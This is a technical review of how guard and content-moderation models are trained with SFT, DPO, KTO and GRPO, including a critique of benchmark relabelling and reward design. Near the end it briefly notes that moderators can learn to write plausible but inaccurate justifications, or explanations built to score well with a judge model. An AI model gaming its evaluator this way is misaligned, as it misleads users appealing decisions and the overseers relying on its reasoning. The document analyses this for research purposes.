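In the DPO stage, Liu and colleagues added the SFT loss to the DPO loss, with a weight of 2, to reduce what they call "model collapse". They don't describe the collapse, but likelihood displacement is one possible cause. Their β was only 0.01, a tenth of the usual default, which held the model loosely to the reference model. The SFT loss helps by directly rewarding a high probability for good outputs, much as it did in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues.

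Much of the effect of this training may come from the supervised part. At the start of training, when α is 1, DPO pushes up the log-probability of a preferred output with a strength of β times one half, or 0.005. GuardReasoner's outputs average about 260 tokens. If the SFT loss applies to the preferred outputs and averages over their tokens, it pushes with a strength of 2/260, or about 0.008. If it sums over the tokens instead, the strength is 2. Either way, SFT initially pushes the model toward correct outputs more strongly than DPO does, though only DPO pushes it away from incorrect ones.

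The ablation has no version that received more SFT on the same hard examples without DPO, so it can't show whether the preference loss itself mattered. Sreedhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a reasoning guard model based on Llama 3.1 8B, repeating the difficult examples in the training data and running a second round of SFT. Average F1 rose from 84.1% to 84.8%, about the same gain as GuardReasoner 8B got from its DPO stage. The benchmarks differ, and they list the lack of a DPO experiment among their limitations. Still, extra training on hard examples could explain most of the improvement from GuardReasoner's DPO stage, regardless of the loss function.

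A newer guard model separates the two steps. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 812,000 examples, then sampled three outputs for each. They set aside the examples with three correct outputs. They used those with none for another round of SFT, with written reasoning to show the model how to reach the right verdict. They turned those with one or two into DPO pairs of correct and incorrect outputs, again built from labels. The extra SFT raised average F1 over prompts and answers from 86.0% to 86.4%, and DPO then raised it to 87.8%.

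This is better evidence for DPO than GuardReasoner's ablation, but the two stages used different examples. SFT used those the model never got right, which are presumably harder to learn from, while DPO used those it sometimes got right. Part of DPO's advantage also came from recovering performance lost during the extra SFT. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, F1 fell from 93.6% to 86.7% after the extra SFT and rose to 92.9% after DPO. On ToxicChat, it fell from 72.3% to 66.0%, then rose to 69.7%.

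DT-Guard also handles contested labels more carefully. When the model GLM-5.1 disagreed with a dataset's label, the researchers had it judge the example three more times. They labelled the example "borderline" if those verdicts were split, rather than safe or unsafe. About 5.5% of the final training data has this label. Experts checked the cases where GLM-5.1 consistently disagreed with the original label.

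### What the reasoning costs

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning for every judgment. The 8B model produced an average of 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for the version trained with SFT on labels alone. This raised the time per query on one H100 GPU from 13.9 to 35.8 milliseconds, so a million comments would take about 10 hours instead of 4. DPO doesn't add to this time, because the model already writes reasoning after SFT. DPO training took 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 25.2 for SFT.

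A platform whose communities write their own rules has more to gain from long reasoning than one that applies a single fixed policy. In a controlled comparison on the same examples, Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning raised average F1 on standard safety benchmarks only from 83.2% to 84.1%, a far smaller gain than Liu and colleagues reported. A single sentence of reasoning did just as well as full reasoning there, and it made the model 35% slower than one without reasoning, compared with 171% slower for full reasoning. But on policies that differed from those in training, F1 was 84.5% without reasoning, 85.4% with one sentence and 87.8% with full reasoning.

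A model can also learn from reasoning during training without writing any when it classifies. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, and it scored 84.7% on the standard benchmarks when it gave only verdicts. DT-Guard also works this way. But the mixture matters. When Liu, Miao and colleagues trained their model on reasoning for every example and then had it answer without any, average F1 fell from 85.6% to 82.8%. The drawback of giving only verdicts is that users and human reviewers get no explanation.

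### The relabelling study

Some of GuardReasoner's apparent errors may be errors in the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues took a sample of the verdicts that conflicted with the original labels and asked three annotators with expertise in language models to label those examples again. The annotators saw GuardReasoner's verdicts and explanations. They agreed with each other 93.8% of the time, and a majority vote settled the rest. The researchers then scored several models against the corrected labels for harmful prompts:

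| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 | 89.92 | +8.83 |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 78.00 | 81.28 | +3.28 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 68.47 | 69.37 | +0.90 |

GuardReasoner's lead over LLaMA Guard 3, Meta's guard model, grew from 12.6 to 20.6 points. GuardReasoner 8B's average score across all three tasks rose from 84.09 to 90.98.

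The relabeling procedure almost guaranteed that GuardReasoner would come out ahead. Annotators reviewed only the examples where GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label, and each verdict has two options, so every changed label turned one of its errors into a correct answer. Nobody looked for examples where GuardReasoner and the label were both wrong.

The moderator from the first section, which made 15 errors on 100 comments and had an F1 of 0.67, shows how much this can matter. A second moderator could have the same numbers of misses and false flags, but on different comments. Suppose reviewers check only the first moderator's errors and decide that four of its false flags were real violations and one of its misses was acceptable. Its F1 rises to 0.79. The second moderator had agreed with the old labels on those five comments, so its F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.58. It might have gained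 just as much if the reviewers had checked its errors instead.

Showing annotators the explanations adds a second bias. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled text for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which moved the labels towards the model's own. When the researchers used these labels to score models, F1 on some labels was up to 0.56 higher than with labels from people who had worked alone. An explanation can have this effect even if it omits the verdict, a risk that *Closing the Loop* (2023) raises in a study of people labelling sponsored posts. GuardReasoner's three annotators all saw the same explanation and the same verdict, so their high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

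Even so, some of the corrections were probably right. If the changed labels had merely copied GuardReasoner's mistakes, a model that makes different mistakes should have lost points, but LLaMA Guard 3 gained slightly on prompts, by 1.9 points on answers and by 4.5 on refusals. GPT-4o's gain is less informative, since GuardReasoner was trained on GPT-4o's reasoning and may make similar judgments. A fair estimate would need annotators to relabel a random sample of all the examples without seeing any model's output. Until someone does that, the original scores are safer for comparing GuardReasoner with its rivals. Liu and colleagues describe human agreement with the model's explained predictions as "a crude proxy for explainability".

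GuardReasoner's training data came partly from the same dataset families as its benchmarks, so if many benchmark labels are wrong, many training labels may be wrong too. Hard-sample DPO could make this worse because it gives extra weight to examples where the model keeps contradicting the label.

### ReasoningShield

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which can contain dangerous details even when the answer itself is a refusal. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained guard models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to detect such content. Like GuardReasoner, ReasoningShield is trained with SFT and then DPO, but its preference pairs come from disagreement between models rather than one model's inconsistency.

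Three larger models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, each analysed 7,000 chains of thought and rated them safe, potentially harmful or harmful. The 4,358 on which all three agreed became the SFT data, and the other 2,642 supplied the DPO pairs. For these, the correct label was usually the rating that two of the three models gave, and human experts decided only when all three differed. In each pair, the preferred answer was an analysis that reached the final label, and the rejected answer was one that didn't.

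The DPO stage appears to have helped much more here than in GuardReasoner. The 1B model's F1 was 76.8% on chains of thought and 72.5% on ordinary answers with SFT alone, and 86.3% and 81.3% with SFT and DPO. Li and colleagues used the same amount of data for both versions, which makes this a fairer comparison than GuardReasoner's, but they don't say whether the SFT-only version trained on the disputed examples. If it didn't, the gain of about nine points could come from the harder examples rather than DPO. GuardReasoner's SFT stage had already covered the full training set, including the examples that later became pairs, so its DPO stage had less left to add.

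ReasoningShield also beat GuardReasoner on chains of thought, by 87.5% to 78.7% for the 1B models and 89.6% to 80.0% for the 3B models. Both systems use the same Llama base models at these sizes. The test favours ReasoningShield because GuardReasoner was trained on prompts and answers, not chains of thought.

Annotators checked whether ReasoningShield's analyses of 120 risky chains of thought were useful by looking for at least one piece of evidence in each analysis that supported the correct rating. They found it in 89.2% of the 3B model's analyses, compared with 54.2% for the Llama model it started from. The comparison doesn't separate DPO's contribution from SFT's, but it suggests that training on data built from labels can improve explanations as well as verdicts.

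The middle category, "potentially harmful", remained the hardest. The 3B model correctly rated 98.9% of harmful chains of thought but only 81.7% of potentially harmful ones. Some of its errors came from hedged wording such as "theoretically speaking", which could make risky content look safe. Educational discussions of sensitive topics could look more dangerous than they were. Li and colleagues suggest automating decisions on clearly harmful content and sending potentially harmful content to human reviewers.

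## SMARTER: DPO for hate-speech labels with few examples

GuardReasoner had more than 127,000 labelled examples and could build a preference pair only from an example that a model sometimes got wrong. A platform that has just written a new rule may have only a few hundred labelled posts. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) gets several preference pairs from each post by having the model argue for the wrong labels.

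### An explanation for every label

Suppose a site sorts posts into hate, offensive and normal, and the correct label for one post is "offensive". For each label, the model receives the post, the label and its definition, and writes an explanation of why the label fits, ending with the label itself. Language models tend to go along with whatever a prompt assumes, so the model will usually argue for the wrong labels too. DPO then trains the model to prefer the explanation for "offensive" to each of the other two.

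Every post yields one pair for each wrong label. With three possible labels, 100 posts yield 100 × (3 − 1) = 200 pairs, and with six labels they yield 500. These pairs are built from the labels, since nobody compares the explanations.

Unlike GuardReasoner's method, SMARTER also works on posts that the model always or never judges correctly. But its rejected answers are mistakes generated deliberately, while GuardReasoner's are errors the model really made, which may be more useful to train against. Each labelling error in the dataset also spoils two training pairs. If a post is really hate speech but the dataset calls it offensive, one pair trains the model to reject the right explanation, and the other compares two wrong ones.

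"Few examples" also needs some qualification, because the models went through two rounds of SFT before DPO. The first used HateCOT, a collection of toxic posts with labels, definitions and machine-written explanations. The second used the few posts from the target dataset, again with explanations that already existed. A developer starting from an ordinary chat model would have less to build on.

### Results with 16 to 256 posts per label

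Nghiem and colleagues used three tasks. HateXplain contains posts from Gab and Twitter that are hateful, offensive or normal. Latent Hate contains tweets with explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. Implicit Hate divides the implicitly hateful tweets into six kinds, such as irony and incitement to violence. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, on 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 posts per label. For HateXplain, 256 posts per label is 768 posts in total, or 6% of the training data.

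At that size, DPO raised Llama's macro-F1 on HateXplain from 0.58 to 0.64. The original Llama, without HateCOT or any other extra training, had scored 0.52. DPO therefore contributed about as much as the two rounds of SFT together. It also helped in nearly all the smaller experiments. The exceptions were two ties and one small loss, for T5 on Latent Hate with 16 posts per label. These are the macro-F1 scores at 256 posts per label, with some comparisons:

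| Model | HateXplain | Latent Hate | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with DPO | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| T5 with DPO | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Llama, all training data | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| T5, all training data | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-chat, no examples | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-chat, 16 examples per label | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Llama with DPO beat GPT-5-chat on every task, with or without examples in GPT-5-chat's prompt. T5 with DPO did too, except that it tied on HateXplain when GPT-5-chat had examples. Some of these leads were just 0.01 or 0.02. On Implicit Hate, the reduction in labels is modest, because 256 posts per label is already 57% of the training data.

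The most surprising result is on Latent Hate, where Llama with DPO beat the Llama trained on all the data by 0.69 to 0.62, using 7% of the posts. DPO may not explain the gap, because the fully trained models learned to give labels without explanations. The DPO models also trained on equal numbers of posts for each label, and the test set had 400 posts for each label. A model trained on all the data in its original proportions could lean towards the most common label and lose points on that test. Measuring how much DPO makes up for missing labels would require training the full-data model on explanations and balanced classes too.

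### Why Kahneman-Tversky Optimization did badly

The same explanations can also be used for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single approvals and disapprovals instead of pairs. With three possible labels, 100 posts give 100 approved explanations and 200 disapproved ones. Nghiem and colleagues tried KTO on Llama with 256 posts per label. It made no real difference on HateXplain and left the model worse than SFT alone on the other two tasks.

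SMARTER suggests that DPO sharpens the model's judgement by comparing a right answer directly with a wrong one, and that marking each answer separately gives too weak a signal when labels differ only slightly. This hypothesis is plausible, but the paper did not test it.

Their learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model's parameters, suggest a more mundane explanation. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's, and they recommend starting at 0.000005. Nghiem and colleagues used 0.0000005 for KTO on all three tasks. Their learning rate for DPO was 20 times as high on HateXplain, 100 times as high on Implicit Hate and 200 times as high on Latent Hate.

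The data were also imbalanced, with two disapproved explanations for every approved one on the three-label tasks and five on Implicit Hate. Under the rule of thumb from Ethayarajh and colleagues, each approval should count 2 to 3 times as much as a disapproval on the three-label tasks, and 5 to 7.5 times as much on Implicit Hate. Nghiem and colleagues used the default loss and don't mention any such weighting.

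A tiny learning rate explains the lack of any effect on HateXplain better than it explains the damage elsewhere. The surplus of disapprovals might have caused that damage, but nobody has tested this. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence of how KTO would perform with suitable settings.

KTO did better in an earlier study, *Refining Input Guardrails*, in which Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) used 400 examples to train four models to detect malicious prompts. KTO slightly outperformed DPO on every model except Llama 3 8B. The task was easier because the harmless prompts were everyday questions, but the result shows that KTO can work for a classifier that explains its decisions.

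### The explanations people preferred

Nghiem and colleagues then asked people whose explanations were better, Llama's or T5's. They used the DPO versions trained on 128 posts per label and gave both models the correct labels of 384 HateXplain posts to explain. On 42 posts, at least one model ignored the instruction and gave a different label, which left 342. Fourteen American crowdworkers saw the two explanations in random order and chose the better one, considering its clarity, its reasoning and how well it applied the label's definition. These are the majority choices:

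| Correct label | Preferred T5 | Preferred Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 73 |
| Offensive | 63 | 64 |
| Hate | 54 | 63 |

Llama won 58% of the comparisons overall, but almost all of its lead came from normal posts. On offensive and hateful posts, where a moderator most needs to justify a decision, it won 52%.

Both models had already been through DPO, so the study can't show whether DPO improves explanations. It also gave both models the right answer, so any link between preferred explanations and more accurate labels has to be looked for in the models' other results. Llama was the more accurate of these two versions on HateXplain, with a macro-F1 of 0.63 against 0.60, but a single pair of models is very weak evidence for a link.

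In the next, more informative experiment, Nghiem and colleagues had each model explain the correct labels of another 128 posts per label, and trained the other model on those explanations, first with SFT alone and then with SFT and DPO. With Llama's explanations, T5 reached a macro-F1 of 0.66 on HateXplain, compared with 0.62 when it learned from the same number of posts using only its own explanations. It also improved slightly on the other two tasks. Llama mostly gained nothing from T5's explanations, and SFT on them cut its HateXplain score from 0.63 to 0.58.

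This fits the idea that models learn better from the explanations people prefer. But Llama is nearly three times the size of T5, and smaller models often learn well from larger ones regardless of which explanations people prefer. SFT on T5's explanations also raised Llama's score on Latent Hate from 0.62 to 0.66, which is a counterexample. The researchers used all of Llama's explanations, including those that lost the vote or were never rated. A direct test would be to train one copy of T5 on the winning explanations and another on the losing ones.

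An explanation can also be persuasive and wrong. One HateXplain post containing a homophobic slur is labeled "hate". The first version of Llama labeled it offensive, explaining that the slur was rude and insulting to people because of their sexual orientation. After training on T5's explanations, Llama labeled it hate, explaining that the slur demeaned a group because of its sexual orientation. The two explanations are about equally well written and describe the post in almost the same way. GPT-4o-mini judged that more than 96% of such explanations supported the model's label, but this only shows that the models rarely contradict themselves.

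### BiasGuard

In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) also trained a model with DPO on pairs built from labels, but gave it long written rules as well. BiasGuard decides whether a text written by a language model is biased against a social group. The rules require it to identify the group, work out what the speaker means and then apply seven standards. One of them is meant to prevent it from flagging text that mentions a prejudice in order to reject it.

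Fan and colleagues used SFT to train a 14-billion-parameter model on the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which had worked through the rules on labelled examples. The smaller model then judged each text eight times, and the researchers paired its correct outputs with its incorrect ones for DPO. These pairs are closer to GuardReasoner's than to SMARTER's. The researchers call this stage reinforcement learning, although it uses the ordinary DPO loss.

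They tested BiasGuard on two datasets that had supplied its training examples, ToxiGen and RedditBias, and on three that had not. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | ToxiGen | RedditBias | Implicit Toxicity | Gab Hate | SBIC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.75 | 53.90 | 54.25 | 62.10 | 58.00 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o with the rules | 68.35 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 70.94 | 80.80 | 74.0 |
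| DeepSeek 32B with the rules | 70.83 | 71.55 | 62.44 | 67.95 | 93.60 | 73.3 |
| BiasGuard | 73.15 | 79.30 | 81.00 | 71.25 | 74.00 | 75.7 |

On three of the five datasets, BiasGuard was the most accurate system tested. On ToxiGen, a classifier trained on that dataset did better, scoring 90.30. On SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, BiasGuard scored almost 20 points lower than its DeepSeek teacher model.

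Putting the rules in GPT-4o's prompt raised its average accuracy by 15 points, and BiasGuard beat that version by less than 2. BiasGuard's average false-alarm rate was barely lower, at 8.8% compared with 9.2%. BiasGuard is probably much smaller and cheaper to run than GPT-4o, which may justify the training, but a better prompt seems to provide most of the gain over an ordinary assistant.

The ablation compares the untrained model, the same model with the rules, two versions with SFT, and the final version with DPO. Fan and colleagues report that the rules alone helped and that DPO improved results significantly further. As in GuardReasoner's ablation, no version received extra SFT in place of DPO.

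### Would more supervised training have done as well?

SMARTER has the same gap. Its DPO stage gives the model several more passes over posts it has already seen, along with new explanations of their correct labels, and either could help without any rejected answers. The cross-model experiment offers a partial check, because T5 received SFT on new posts both with and without DPO:

| T5's macro-F1 | HateXplain | Latent Hate | Implicit Hate |
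|---|---|---|---|
| Before cross-model training | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| SFT on Llama's explanations | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| SFT and DPO on Llama's explanations | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

T5 improved more with SFT followed by DPO than with more SFT, even with twice as many labelled posts. The DPO version also trained for longer, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it is the best evidence in SMARTER that the rejected answers matter.

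Other studies are less favourable to DPO. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to detect hateful memes. For DPO, they sampled explanations with verdicts from the model and preferred those whose verdicts matched the label. For SFT, they trained on the labels alone. When both kinds of model had to explain before deciding, SFT did better on two of the three datasets at both sizes, and DPO was about a point ahead on the third. On the HatefulMemes dataset, DPO raised the larger model's macro-F1 from 72.5% to 73.6%, but SFT on hateful-or-harmless labels raised it to 74.5%. The larger model scored 75.0% when it gave its verdict without an explanation. SFT on the labels also consistently beat SFT on the preferred explanations.

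*BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Gupta, Kumar and Sinha, 2026) comes closest to answering the question for text. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,222 posts to recognise polarising ones, such as those that vilify or dehumanise a group. Macro-F1 on the test set was 0.771 after three passes of SFT with explanations and 0.780 after ten. DPO then raised it to 0.789, so about half of the total improvement came from the extra SFT. A model given three passes of SFT on labels alone scored 0.781.

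The gain from DPO looks even smaller as a count of mistakes. Out of 1,452 posts, the model with ten passes of SFT missed 158 polarising ones and wrongly flagged 137. With DPO, it missed 132 and wrongly flagged 155, which is eight fewer mistakes. DPO mainly made the model more likely to flag posts. When DPO used 721 pairs instead of a filtered set of 330, the model missed just 64 posts but wrongly flagged 274, and macro-F1 fell to 0.764. An operator can often make a similar trade without further training, by lowering the confidence a model needs to flag a post.

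Gupta and colleagues also found that DPO needs a suitable starting model. When they used their DPO data, which included explanations, to train a model that had learned only labels, its macro-F1 fell from 0.781 to 0.699. Rafailov and colleagues had advised starting from a model that could plausibly have written the answers in the preference pairs, but this one had never learned to write explanations.

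Two further studies found that most of the improvement came from SFT. In *CARO* (2026), a moderator that reasons by analogy with similar cases, the first round of SFT raised F1 from 64.3% to 85.5%, and DPO added only a modest improvement. DPO made the model use explicit analogies much more often, so it changed the model's reasoning more than its verdicts. Kazemi Rad and colleagues found that DPO and KTO added little to SFT. They suspected that their models needed a larger and more varied set of rejected answers for each prompt. SMARTER provides this by rejecting an explanation for every wrong label.

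That may partly explain why DPO helped so much more in SMARTER than elsewhere. Scarce data and closely related labels could also have contributed, since SFT on a few hundred posts gives a model little chance to learn where "offensive" ends and "hate" begins. With thousands of labelled posts and a yes-or-no decision, more SFT would probably match DPO or come within a point of it. DPO is worth trying when there are only a few hundred posts and several labels, but the developer should also continue SFT on the same posts for as long as the DPO training, once with bare labels and once with the preferred explanations. The developer can then keep whichever model does best on posts it has not seen.

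## Reinforcement learning against labels and written policies

GuardReasoner and SMARTER both turned labels into stored pairs of right and wrong answers. A developer with labels can also skip the pairs, because a program can score any new verdict by comparing it with the label. Reinforcement learning trains on those scores directly, and it has become the main alternative to DPO for teaching moderators to judge content. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute than PPO.

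### A group of four verdicts

In each step of GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or a judge model scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected score, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

Take the comment "Only an idiot would believe that study", and suppose an expert has labelled it "remove". The model writes four outputs. A and B reach the verdict "remove", and C and D reach "keep". A contains sound reasoning, C contains long but faulty reasoning, and B and D contain none. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. GRPO computes an advantage for each output:

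advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A and B each have an advantage of +1, and C and D each have −1. For each output, GRPO divides the probability under the updated model by the probability under the model that generated it, then multiplies this ratio by the output's advantage. It trains the model to raise the average of these products. It restricts the ratio to a narrow band around 1 so that one batch can't change the model too much. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.

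If only one of the four verdicts were correct, it would have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so a rare success on a hard comment counts for more. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that comment. GuardReasoner also discarded such examples.

GuardReasoner collected its outputs before DPO began. GRPO collects new ones throughout training, so it trains on the mistakes the model currently makes. But it doesn't preserve disagreement between evaluators. Suppose 80% of them would remove a comment, and each label records one person's vote. A model that removes it with probability p earns an average reward of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1, so without a KL penalty the best strategy is to remove the comment every time.

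### Meta's experiments

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on three moderation tasks from Meta's products. They don't name the policies involved. In each task, the model reads a policy and some content, works through the policy step by step, and decides whether the content violates it. The prompt can also include account details such as country, follower count and recent posts.

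Good labels are scarce even at Meta. Expert reviewers need a couple of months of training and then produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises the cost at least tenfold.

GRPO on a few hundred examples often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands, the basis for the paper's claim of tenfold data efficiency. The researchers also tried GRPO after SFT and measured recall at 90% precision, the share of violations a moderator can catch while 90% of its flags are correct. GRPO typically raised this recall by 5 to 15 percentage points after SFT on thousands of examples, but added little after SFT on tens of thousands.

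This comparison may overstate GRPO's advantage. The researchers describe its few hundred examples as high-quality and sampled in the same way as their ground-truth standard. If the much larger SFT sets were noisier, better labels would explain part of the difference. GRPO also needed a lot of computation. On one task, recall at 90% precision was 0.17 with 8 outputs per group, 0.31 with 32 and 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128.

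The paper's figure of a hundredfold gain in data efficiency comes from a single task and model. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge each of 677 examples six times and picked out the 61 on which its verdicts conflicted. GRPO on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for GRPO on the full set, and did about as well as SFT on all the data available for it. The reported subsets of 61 disputed, 566 easy and 76 hard examples add up to 703, not 677. The researchers also write that removing the hard examples, which the model always got wrong, improved performance, but removing only those lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86.

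The idea is still attractive because finding conflicting verdicts requires no labels. A platform could run a model several times on unlabelled posts and ask its experts to label only the posts where the verdicts differ.

GRPO seems to have made the models' outputs more consistent, more than it taught the models anything new. On another task, a single output from the SFT model was correct 72% of the time, compared with 82% after GRPO. With a majority vote over 32 outputs, the figures were 77% and 83%. Voting alone gave the SFT model half of GRPO's 10-point improvement, although it requires 32 outputs for every decision.

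### Rewarding more than the verdict

When the Meta team rewarded little besides the final verdict, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The group of four outputs shows how this can happen. Output B, which gives only a verdict, has the same advantage as output A, which also gives its reasons, so the reward gives the model no incentive to keep its reasoning.

The researchers therefore combined four rewards with equal weight: a correct verdict, the required format, a length within a target range, and reasoning that satisfies a rubric. A judge model or human annotations supply the rubric score, for example by checking whether the reasoning compares two profile pictures correctly. Suppose all four outputs have the right format, A and C have the right length, and only A satisfies the rubric:

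| Output | Verdict reward only | Advantage | Four rewards averaged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, sound reasoning | 1 | +1.00 | 1.00 | +1.61 |
| B: correct, no reasoning | 1 | +1.00 | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| C: wrong, faulty reasoning | 0 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| D: wrong, no reasoning | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.15 |

Training now discourages B as much as C, even though B's verdict is right. A platform that cares mainly about verdicts might want to give them more than a quarter of the weight.

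The extra rewards also improved the verdicts. Compared with rewarding only the verdict and format, they raised F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.47 to 0.60 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though the margins of error were wide. The rubric helped both models, but the length reward helped only Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Running SFT before GRPO kept the model's reasoning orderly, but the model made more factual errors because it learned to write plausible arguments for whatever verdict matched the label. These explanations are little use to someone deciding whether to appeal. Without SFT first, the model tended to ignore its instructions.

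The model's confidence was also a poor basis for setting thresholds. Its reasoning usually reveals the conclusion before it writes the verdict, so the probability of that verdict is close to 0 or 1. On one task, recall at 90% precision was only 5%. It rose to 59% when the model gave a first verdict, answered specific questions about the content (such as whether it contained a link) and then decided again. On another task, averaging the probabilities from four lines of reasoning raised recall by 5 points.

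### GuardReasoner-Omni and AdaGuard

The first GuardReasoner used DPO after SFT. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used GRPO after SFT to train a guard model that judges text, images, video and audio. They ran SFT on 181,000 examples with written reasoning, then GRPO on the examples where the model's verdicts were inconsistent. An output earns half a point for judging the user's prompt correctly and half for judging the chatbot's answer correctly. Outputs over a target length lose part of this reward, but only if both verdicts are right, so the model can still reason at length about cases it hasn't solved.

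| Model | Training | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers | Tokens per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | SFT | 85.34 | 71.46 | 278 |
| | GRPO, no length penalty | 86.19 | 71.43 | 281 |
| | GRPO | 86.20 | 72.77 | 177 |
| 7B | SFT | 85.35 | 71.81 | 280 |
| | GRPO, no length penalty | 86.05 | 73.05 | 280 |
| | GRPO | 86.39 | 72.85 | 177 |

GRPO added about a point, similar to the gain from DPO in the first GuardReasoner, and the length penalty cut the output by more than a third. Even without that penalty, the reasoning didn't lengthen or collapse as it had in Meta's work, possibly because the model had first learned from written reasoning.

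On text alone, the new 3B model scores higher than the old one on prompts (83.8 against 80.4) but lower on answers (75.3 against 76.9). The two have different base models and training data, so these scores are little evidence of how GRPO compares with DPO. The ablation doesn't include a version trained with DPO, or one with more SFT on the same hard examples.

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from the bank Capital One, reports larger gains. The model receives a list of written policies with each message and gives a verdict on each policy. It can reason about all of the policies, none of them, or only those it classifies as hard.

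To teach the model when reasoning is worthwhile, the researchers compared its verdicts on the same policy with and without reasoning. The model receives a reward of 1.5 when reasoning corrects a wrong verdict and a penalty of 1.25 when reasoning turns a right verdict wrong. If both verdicts are wrong, the penalty is 0.75, and if both are right, the reward is 1 for a hard policy and 0.8 for an easy one. A judge model's rating of the reasoning then adjusts these amounts, but a high rating can never reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict.

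Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested two models with about 4 billion parameters on policies from 20 categories that they had kept out of training:

| Stage | Gemma: F1 | Gemma: policies reasoned about | Nemotron: F1 | Nemotron: policies reasoned about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.8 | 21.9% | 26.8 | 56.2% |
| SFT | 76.5 | 0.4% | 46.3 | 0% |
| GRPO | 80.1 | 31.8% | 64.5 | 36.3% |

These results come from the mode in which the model chooses when to reason, and after SFT it almost never did. Forcing the Gemma model to reason after SFT raised its F1 on hard policies by 7 to 9 points, so part of GRPO's gain came from getting the model to reason again. By the end of training, reasoning changed about 23% of the Gemma verdicts it was used for from wrong to right, and about 17% from right to wrong.

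The comparison with unreasoned verdicts mainly saved computation. Without it, the Gemma model soon used reasoning for nearly every policy and scored about 80. The comparison cut reasoning to 25% of policies, with a score of 78.1. Adding the judge's ratings raised the score to 80.0, with reasoning used for 37% of policies. The test policies came from the same automated process as the training data, so AdaGuard's performance on policies that companies use is still unknown.

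GRPO can also make a guard model worse. When Sreedhar and colleagues applied it to difficult examples, average F1 fell by 1.1%, whereas more SFT on such examples had helped slightly. They tried groups of 4 to 16 outputs. Meta's model did badly on one task with groups that small, so larger groups might have worked better.

### Moderators that read the policy

AdaGuard takes the policy as input along with each message, like a chat assistant with a site's rules in its prompt. Several developers now train moderation models specifically to work this way. The same model could apply a rule about cheating on a game forum and a rule about fake reviews on a review site.

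The best-known example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models with downloadable weights. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they use an approach the company developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained with reinforcement learning to match experts' judgments. In one internal test, the models had to apply several policies to each text, and an answer counted only if every verdict was correct. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracies of 46.3% for the larger model, 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These figures look low because the scoring is strict; with five policies per text and independent errors, 46.3% would mean getting each policy right about 86% of the time.

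OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reasons about a written policy, and that this reasoning takes a lot of computation. In some of its product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power. OpenAI reduces the computation by using small classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look.

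OpenAI also chose not to train the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard directly, so that it would stay useful for understanding how the model decides. Meta's rubric reward does train the reasoning directly. This can improve explanations, but a model may also learn to write explanations that the judge scores highly. Reasoning that isn't trained directly can still be inaccurate, since OpenAI warns that it can refer to policies the model wasn't given.

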